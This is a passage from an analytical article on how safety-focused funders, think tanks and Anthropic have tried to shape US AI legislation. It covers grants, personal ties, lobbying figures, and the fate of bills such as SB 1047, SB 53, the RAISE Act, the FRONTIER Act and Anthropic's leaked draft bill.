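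| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | late 2022 |
| RAND, for AI risks | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
| RAND, for biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |

CSET's two grants total $97 million, more than 30 times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first Horizon fellows. CSET and RAND also hosted fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded. The Center for a New American Security, which specialises in defence, received several smaller grants, including one in 2020 for Paul Scharre's work. Scharre later argued for licensing advanced AI.

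The think tanks denied that this money affected their conclusions. RAND said it had strict rules against influence by funders, and CSET said it kept complete discretion over its research and recommendations. Both statements may well be true, but a funder that chooses people whose views it already likes has no need to interfere. Open Philanthropy let Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, decide how to spend both RAND grants. Matheny is a prominent figure in effective altruism and was earlier the founding director of CSET. Grants like these help set the agenda, since they pay for expertise on catastrophic risk that a congressional committee can call on when it starts to think about AI.

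The clearest attempt to influence legislation came from a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott. In April 2023, the month of RAND's grant for AI risks, Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He told the recipients it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the proposal had not been final.

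That September, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests it reinforced a fear he already had. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee, and he told colleagues that RAND's analyses had informed a forthcoming executive action, according to the Washington Examiner.

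Critics expected licensing to help the largest AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with licensing, and that experts funded by Open Philanthropy might entrench OpenAI and Anthropic by promoting it. Levine answered that rules for frontier models would burden those companies and favour start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. Levine is right about start-ups that never build a frontier model, but Raji has the better argument about a company trying to reach the frontier, because it would need a licence just when it became a serious competitor.

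Anthropic's co-founder Clark, however, had opposed licensing in a June 2023 tweet because it "looks like picking winners", whereas OpenAI's Altman had asked for licences. So the two RAND experts in Open Philanthropy's circle were urging Congress to adopt a rule that critics expected to profit Anthropic but that its co-founder opposed. A tweet commits a company to very little, and Anthropic could have profited from a regime that it opposed in public. Still, the disagreement is evidence against the idea that these experts were working on Anthropic's behalf.

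### Financial and personal ties to Anthropic

Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic and took part in its $124 million funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funds a good deal of AI safety work, led the round. Bordelon also reported several personal ties. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once lived with her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive. In September 2023 Matheny became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors.

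Matheny left the trust at the end of 2023 and Muehlhauser left the board in 2024, which ended two formal links between Anthropic and the network its critics are suspicious of. Karnofsky, who already had a family connection to Anthropic, went to work for the company in 2025.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, which gave it a much larger stake than Moskovitz's early investment gave him. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then one of effective altruism's best-known donors. The exchange collapsed later that year, and its bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024 to repay creditors, so this holding no longer gives any effective altruist donor a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

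Moskovitz promised in 2023 that any returns on his own investment would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". Levine added that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and called it "misguided" to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees were acting for money. If Moskovitz keeps his promise, a law that helps Anthropic won't make him richer, but it would give his foundation more money for grants. That is still a financial interest, though a much weaker motive than personal profit, since Moskovitz already had plenty of money to give away (Politico put his fortune at nearly $19 billion).

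The investments, marriage and board seats are on record, and critics infer from them that the funder's policy work serves the company. Stretton went further, saying that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Horizon is not an AI company, and Bordelon describes only one fellow as coming directly from a developer, OpenAI. Stretton's concern about conflicts of interest is more reasonable than his description of the fellows, because conflict rules exist to prevent temptation and don't require proof that anyone gave in to it.

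OpenAI also had many ties to the same people. One was the $30 million grant, which Levine said was for safety work and did not buy shares. Altman had also led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI. In 2023 critics therefore named both OpenAI and Anthropic as likely beneficiaries. If such ties were enough to make policy work help a company, it should have helped OpenAI a good deal too.

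Anthropic has also hired people directly from government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, both joined the company in 2025 after serving under President Biden. Former officials know how agencies make decisions and whom to call. But a job offer made after someone leaves office is weak evidence about what they did in office. Contacts from the Biden years are also probably less useful to a company dealing with the Trump administration.

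### What the lobbying disclosures show

Anthropic and its critics at Andreessen Horowitz started lobbying in Washington at about the same time. Both registered for the first time in 2023, and Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that the venture firm spent $120,000 in the third quarter of that year and Anthropic at least $50,000. Andreessen Horowitz was still ahead in the first half of 2025, when it spent $1.44 million to Anthropic's $1.27 million, according to quarterly figures from Axios (2025). (The venture firm's lobbying also covered digital assets.)

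Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Meta still spent far more. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry.

| Company | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
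| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $26.29m | $13.1m | $5.9m |
| Google | $13.10m | about $6.5m | usually over $3m a quarter |
| Microsoft | $9.36m | about $5m | usually at least $2m a quarter |
| Nvidia | $4.9m | $1.25m (April to June only) | $2.15m |
| Anthropic | $3.1m | $3.53m | $2.11m |
| OpenAI | $1.18m (January to June only) | $2.22m | $1.53m |

Meta's total for the first half of 2026 combines Fortune's (2026) first-quarter figure with Axios's second-quarter figure. Nvidia's first-half figure is from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), and the other four are from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays figures from the Financial Times. For the third quarter, Meta's figure is from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and those for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI are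 from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The usual levels for Google and Microsoft are from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

In 2025 Meta spent more than eight times as much on lobbying as Anthropic. By the third quarter of 2026 the ratio had fallen to a little under three, and Anthropic's spending had reached Microsoft's usual level. Anthropic has also outspent OpenAI in every quarter of 2026 so far, so it is no longer a minor presence in Washington.

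Published lobbying figures are inexact and vary by source. Issue One, a political reform group, puts spending by Google's parent company at $5.3 million for the second quarter of 2026, while Axios gives $3.57 million for Google. Infobae says Nvidia spent $6 million in 2025, $1.1 million more than Bloomberg's total. For the third quarter of 2026, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, but the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million.

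Infobae attributes that last gap to accounting. Nvidia reports under a definition in the tax code, which can include state lobbying and appeals to the public, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the federal lobbying law. The different definitions make Nvidia's total hard to compare closely with the other two, but they do not clearly explain how $1.7 million could be added to the sum of the same three filings. POGO may have counted something else as well.

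Comparisons with the largest companies are also rough because those companies lobby on more than AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) noted that Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple also lobby on content moderation, taxes, trade, privacy, online safety and copyright. Only part of Meta's $26 million went on AI, so it outspent Anthropic on that subject by less than eight to one. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* tried to isolate AI and found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. Anthropic's entire lobbying budget that year equaled about 2% of this sum.

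In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity, but also on defence procurement, health care and funding for an Energy Department programme. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company's models went offline while it tried to negotiate. Some of the increase in its lobbying spending may therefore have gone toward defending itself against the government, which it would have had little need to do if it had captured its regulators.

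A company's lobbying filings list the subjects it lobbied on, but not which side it took. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic reported lobbying on the Kids Online Safety Act and on a bill that would make data-centre developers pay for their electricity. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) pointed out that a reader would need the company's public statements to learn whether it supported those provisions.

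Some safety campaigners say they are hopelessly outspent. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit called the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". He was exaggerating, because one of the three companies whose record spending he was discussing, Anthropic, publicly supports some binding rules. He also left out philanthropic money, such as the $11.8 million that Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023, which was almost four times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

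Federal lobbying reports omit research grants, fellows' salaries and most state lobbying, including the work that companies and advocates did in Sacramento on California's AI bills. The missing state lobbying matters a great deal for the dispute with Sacks, whose complaint was about state laws.

Government appointments don't appear in the totals either, and they may give better access than lobbyists can. Matheny oversaw policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House before he went to RAND. Under Trump, Andreessen, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have received positions advising the White House on AI, according to Issue One.

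## US bills and orders compared with what each side asked for

One can judge whether attempts at influence worked by comparing the final text of a law or order with what each side originally wanted, and by looking at who pressed for the changes in between. If safety-focused groups proposed a provision and legislators removed it after Anthropic objected, the outcome favored Anthropic over the groups.

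That still doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the removal. Several parties usually ask for the same change, and a governor who might veto the bill often has more influence than all of them. Campaigners also tend to ask for more than they expect to get, so they may still get most of what they hoped for after many cuts.

### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Much of it dealt with discrimination, jobs, immigration and the government's own use of AI. Its main requirement for frontier developers was to tell the federal government about training any model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and to share the results of their safety tests.

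Albergotti (2025) writes in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the AI safety movement influenced Biden's orders. RAND is the most likely channel, since Matheny mentioned a forthcoming executive action to colleagues. But he and Alstott favoured licensing, and the order contained no licensing requirement. The White House also had another source for the reporting rule. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and two other companies had promised Biden to test their models before release and share information about risks, and the order made some of what they had promised mandatory.

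Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. That ended whatever RAND had achieved, along with any advantage the rule might have given a cautious developer.

### SB 1047 and Anthropic's two letters

In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced California's SB 1047, the first American bill on frontier models to come close to becoming law. Three outside groups sponsored it, which in California means they helped develop the bill and campaigned for it. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office, lists them as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy.

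The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to test them for the ability to cause critical harm, adopt a written safety and security protocol, and protect whistleblowers. The version that Anthropic first commented on would also have let the state sue developers for large penalties before any harm occurred, and would have created a Frontier Model Division to issue guidance. Legislators planned to require outside audits from 2028, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

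Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic "publicly opposed" the bill, but the company's own letters show a more complicated position.

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee under the heading "Support if Amended". It did not support the bill in its current form and promised support only if legislators made all of its changes. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result. It mainly asked the state to punish companies for catastrophes that happened instead of prescribing how to prevent them. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol and tell the truth about it, but the state would not dictate its contents. If a poor protocol led to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability.

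Legislators amended the bill in mid-August. A week later, in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The two letters together show what it got:

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the August version did |
| --- | --- |
| Limit enforcement before any harm to missing protocols, false statements and imminent danger | Narrowed it a lot, but let the attorney general seek court orders to enforce the whole bill |
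| Drop the Frontier Model Division | Dropped it, and gave some of its powers to an existing agency |
| Let courts consider the quality of a company's protocol when they decide liability | Did so |
| Drop customer checks by cloud computing companies | Kept them |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Left Anthropic's main concerns unaddressed |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Kept the short deadline |

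Anthropic withheld its support for the bill in July. By August it believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was "not certain of this", and it did not quite ask Newsom to sign. Lansing's term "opposed" roughly fits the July letter but is wrong for the August one.

Nearly all the changes Anthropic requested would have eased the bill's requirements for all large developers, including Google and OpenAI. One would mainly have spared smaller firms, by setting a threshold of at least $10 million before the bill covered a company that modified someone else's model. None of these changes looks like an attempt to raise rivals' costs. But the requirement Anthropic liked best, a published safety protocol, would have cost companies without one more than it cost Anthropic, though probably not much more relative to their revenue. Anthropic had already written a protocol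 and called it a reasonable burden, and it told Newsom that some companies still had none.

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Nathan Calvin, who worked on the bill for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, credited a wider group in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, mentioning conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Google and Meta had also written to Wiener with their concerns, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, according to ThePrint.

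The changes didn't win these opponents over. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" with how the bill worked. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators in a *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix it. Wiener and his sponsors got one lukewarm letter in return for giving up a new agency and most enforcement before harm occurs.

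Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions regardless of where it was used. Anthropic's complaint was different. Taken at face value, Newsom's first objection would lead to rules for small developers as well, which Andreessen and his allies would have opposed even more strongly. Wiener replied that the governor thought the bill went both too far and not far enough.

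Newsom may have had other reasons for the veto. He opened his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and one of the bill's sponsors blamed the veto on the "deep pocketed tech industry". The veto blocked a bill that a safety-focused group had sponsored and that Anthropic had come to think was probably worth having.

### SB 53

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature (2025). The state Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 45 to 7.

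The heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, disclose their risk assessments, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* adds that they must share some internal assessments with the state confidentially.

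The bill had much broader support than the critics suggest. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the Service Employees International Union and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, as supporters alongside groups worried about rogue AI. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, also backed it. An earlier California State Assembly analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, as opponents.

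SB 53 is a good place to look for Anthropic's influence on a law, because it looks a lot like the bill the company described in July 2024. Companies write their own frameworks, and the state mainly enforces publication and honesty. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, the deadline Anthropic had requested the year before but did not get. The law omits the earlier proposals for a Frontier Model Division and customer checks.

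Anthropic had called shared liability after a catastrophe "the core of the proposal", but SB 53 has no such rule. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes only an indirect effect on liability, because lawyers could use the published frameworks as evidence in later lawsuits. It also warns that catching a company that broke its own framework would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. In October 2026, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 and was "not the limiting factor", in a reply that the AI policy blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full. The missing liability rule is consistent with his account, but it can't show what Anthropic's lobbyists said in private in 2025.

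Newsom's influence is the best alternative explanation for why SB 53 was lighter than the bill he vetoed. After the veto he set up a working group on frontier models, and Encode told CalMatters that his office had helped shape the final amendments. Anyone who wanted his signature had good reason to write a lighter bill, with or without advice from Anthropic. Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 wrote into law the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all made. The law therefore resembles the practice of several large companies, including some that tried to stop the earlier bill.

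One late change helped Anthropic's smaller rivals. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which according to Transformer left only the largest companies covered. A firm between those figures is exactly the mid-sized developer that a fixed compliance cost hurts most. If Anthropic did suggest an early version of this exemption, as Amodei says, it asked legislators to spare the competitors that it could most easily have burdened. (Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it applied only to large developers, and then signed a law that does the same.)

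### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process in a few months. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, and prohibited them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology trade groups opposed it. Clark said Anthropic had taken no official position, but he thought the bill was too broad and worried that its fines could hurt smaller companies.

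Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes set the revenue threshold at $500 million, removed the ban on risky releases, and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Supporters kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's, and gained a new state office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027. Clark's complaint may have had some influence, but Hochul could also follow California's law, which a large developer had endorsed and a Democratic governor had signed.

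Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill groups SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as "closely related" laws on frontier safety. It names all three as targets for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

### The attempt to stop state laws

Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against it, according to Albergotti, and White House staff came to see the company as an obstacle. Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times article, as Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reported. He wanted Congress and the White House to set a national transparency standard instead.

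Safety-focused groups, Anthropic, state officials, child-safety campaigners and Republicans such as Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene all got the result they wanted from the Senate's 99–1 vote. But Anthropic didn't get the national standard it wanted, and it made enemies in the White House.

After Congress refused to block state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House released a framework for Congress that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

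The pressure on states is clearest in Colorado. Its 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, and the state replaced the law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's objection that the new law lost "many important safety and testing requirements".

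This result partly fits Bender and Gebru's complaint, since Colorado's law about present harms shrank while California's law about catastrophes survived. But xAI and the Trump administration caused the cuts to Colorado's law. Safety-focused groups played no part unless their campaigns drew away people who would otherwise have defended it, which would be very hard to show.

### Chip export controls

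Safety-focused groups and Anthropic have both supported limits on selling advanced chips to China. The limits apply to chips above certain performance levels, not to AI developers. The Biden administration introduced the main controls in 2022 and extended them several times, finally with a rule that also restricted sales to other countries, such as the Gulf states. Many officials who had never heard of effective altruism wanted such limits for military reasons.

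Supporters of chip export controls lost ground under Trump. His administration dropped Biden's last rule and agreed to send chips to the Gulf. Albergotti reports that one of Anthropic's advisers opposed the Gulf deal. Congress left Senator Banks's GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill in December 2025. That same month, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

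*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Nvidia did not spend hugely more than Anthropic on lobbying in 2025, so Huang's personal access to Trump probably mattered more than the money.

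Policy shifted again in November, toward tighter chip controls. Reports that a large Nvidia customer in Singapore had helped get restricted chips into China set off inquiries in Congress. Commerce issued a rule barring Chinese developers from renting computing power on restricted chips abroad, and House leaders of both parties backed adding chip limits to this year's defence bill. Lau and colleagues attribute the shift to the Nvidia scandal and don't mention lobbying by safety-focused groups.

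Controls that hold back Chinese developers help every American company that competes with them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But Anthropic's position on the controls may also hurt it in a way the others avoid. Amodei wrote that this position has caused problems with industry partners on whom the company is "very dependent". He did not name them, but Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic uses, would fit the description.

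### The FRONTIER Act

By June 2026 several federal plans were competing. OpenAI published one on 2 June, a day after Trump signed another executive order on advanced AI. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the central idea of OpenAI's plan as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI was now proposing to build on state legislation, two years after saying that California should leave the matter to Washington.

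That week Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. Its definitions largely followed SB 53 and RAISE, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would also have stopped states from passing certain AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze.

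Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. Its duties increase with the size of the developer:

- **Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations** must publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and tell the government about critical incidents.
- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
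- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also give a government-licensed evaluator continuing access to their records.

The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with possible renewal. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting.

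The power to suspend a model goes far beyond SB 53, and beyond anything left in SB 1047 by August 2024. A government with this power could seriously harm Anthropic by delaying its next model for 90 days while OpenAI released its own.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering developers that had models trained on more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual threshold, and either had AI revenue above $500 million or spent more than $1 billion a year on research and development. These developers would test for four kinds of danger: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. Outside evaluators would review the results. Anthropic wanted some way to block unsafe models and offered policymakers a range of options. It wrote that Congress should override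 state law only if the federal rules matched or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework.

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft bill. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Safety advocates who read the draft disagreed.

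| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could stop a model | Several options, including an agency or a court | The secretary of commerce | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asked |
| Outside evaluators | Possible licensing | Government licence | Registration only |
| State law | Override it only with rigorous federal rules, and narrowly | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports | Override state rules on the same subjects |

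Under the draft bill, a judge could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal department or official could suspend a model's development or use. Developers would pay their own evaluators, but the fee could not depend on the findings. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report on new models and protect whistleblowers.

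Calvin, who had campaigned for SB 1047, was among the angriest critics. He said the draft would leave Americans less protected against catastrophe than existing law does, in comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He objected most to the combination of two provisions. One appeared to stop states and their courts from suspending a dangerous model. The other set an "absurdly high bar" for the federal government, which would have to show that nothing else could prevent an imminent disaster, and the court would also consider the harm to the developer.

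Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and had by then lost a race for Congress, thought the draft was weaker than Anthropic's own framework. He also thought it was weaker than some state laws on internal use, reporting deadlines and the kinds of risk covered. He argued that, by the standard Anthropic had set in June, the draft should not have overridden state law at all. Bores had his own law to defend, but the June text does support him. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that courts would find it even harder to stop an AI that threatened everybody.

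Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable". He credited Anthropic with proposing more than other developers had, including better access for auditors than the FRONTIER Act provides. But he found the draft weaker on the government's power to write rules and shut models down. He was also surprised that evaluators would not need a licence, since they might compete for business by offering the easiest and cheapest audits.

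Bullock also suggested that Anthropic had weakened the powers it did because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them most easily. Anthropic had reason to worry. The Pentagon had banned the company in February 2026, and export restrictions had kept two of its models offline from 12 June until 1 July, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reported. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) argued that the draft would leave regulation to a "comparatively friendly" federal government. That description fits Anthropic's year poorly, although it may suit some of its competitors. The magazine's criticism of the high threshold was stronger, because the threshold would leave out harms such as fraud.

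Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days. Mowshowitz printed his answers with comments of his own:

- **Preemption.** Cimino said it should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that some members of Congress would not vote for a safety law without it. Anthropic would revise the text to show that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model.
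- **Blocking models.** He defended the role of the courts as protection against abuse, and compared it with urgent action on workplace dangers. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever used the power. Mowshowitz answered that in workplace cases a judge can issue an order without notifying the employer first, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo.
- **The threshold.** Cimino said it came from California law, which is true of the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it.
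- **Recent incidents.** He pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use and would require reports when a model broke out of containment. Mowshowitz called the first of these a big improvement.

Cimino also said that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. This is a reasonable defence of a first draft, but companies usually open negotiations by asking for more than they expect to get. On state law and the power to block models, Anthropic had opened by asking for less than it had proposed in its own framework. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei later conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

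The episode is evidence against the theory that safety-focused groups work on Anthropic's behalf. Many of these groups wanted the opposite of what the company proposed on the two most important questions in a federal law: who can stop a model and what states may still do. They publicly attacked the proposal within a day or two. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive with the people who had long seen it as the safety-minded developer.

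It does not clear Anthropic of looking after its own interests. Mowshowitz accused its policy team of protecting the business at the expense of safety, which is close to Olney's advice to the railways to accept a supervisor and make sure that it could do little. But Sacks alleges something different. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would have had the same high bar and the same relief from state rules, so the draft would have protected the whole frontier industry and given Anthropic no obvious advantage over its competitors.

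### The White House accord and Congress now

Anthropic's draft would at least have bound developers by law, unlike the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with Trump on 29 September 2026, seventeen days before the draft leaked. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

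Companies with very different attitudes to regulation signed the same accord, so it gives cautious developers no formal advantage. It may help less cautious ones, which can now claim to have outside checks without supporting any law. Safety-focused groups had wanted outside audits for years, and SB 1047 would have required them. The accord mentions auditors but sets no penalty for ignoring them. Calvin later cited Anthropic's comment after the signing, "you can't do safety from second place", as one reason he doubted the company.

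By early December 2026, Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI safety. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks. In the House, Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her outline of 19 November would make federal law a minimum, so states could keep or pass stricter rules. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require more incident reports, and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors.

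These changes give Calvin and Bores much of what they had asked for in October. They came after elections that gave Democrats, who had mostly resisted overriding state laws, majorities in both chambers from January. Trahan may have listened to the campaigners, or she may have needed less from Republicans. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, the head of a technology trade group still argued for one national approach, while a privacy advocate wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

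### Wins, losses and compromises

| Measure | Safety-focused groups | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's order (2023) | Compromise: reports but no licences, until Trump revoked it | No clear gain or loss |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Loss, after large concessions | Mixed: won several amendments, then Newsom vetoed the bill |
| SB 53 (2025) | Win, with much lighter duties than in SB 1047 | Win, though without the liability rule it had proposed |
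| RAISE Act (2025) | Compromise | Partial win: closer to SB 53 than the version Clark had criticised |
| SB 315 in Illinois (2026) | Probable win, as a third state law of this kind | Unclear |
| Moratorium on state laws (2025) | Win | Win, at a cost in relations with the White House |
| Order 14365 (2025) | Loss | Loss |
| H200 sales to China (2025) | Loss for supporters of chip controls | Loss |
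| White House accord (2026) | Compromise at best | Same terms as its rivals |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Undecided, but moving their way | Undecided |

The groups' clearest wins, SB 53 and the defeat of the moratorium, came when unions, state politicians or nearly the whole Senate supported them. Anthropic sided with them both times. Anthropic and the groups both lost when a determined opponent had power over the decision, as with the order against state laws and the sale of chips to China.

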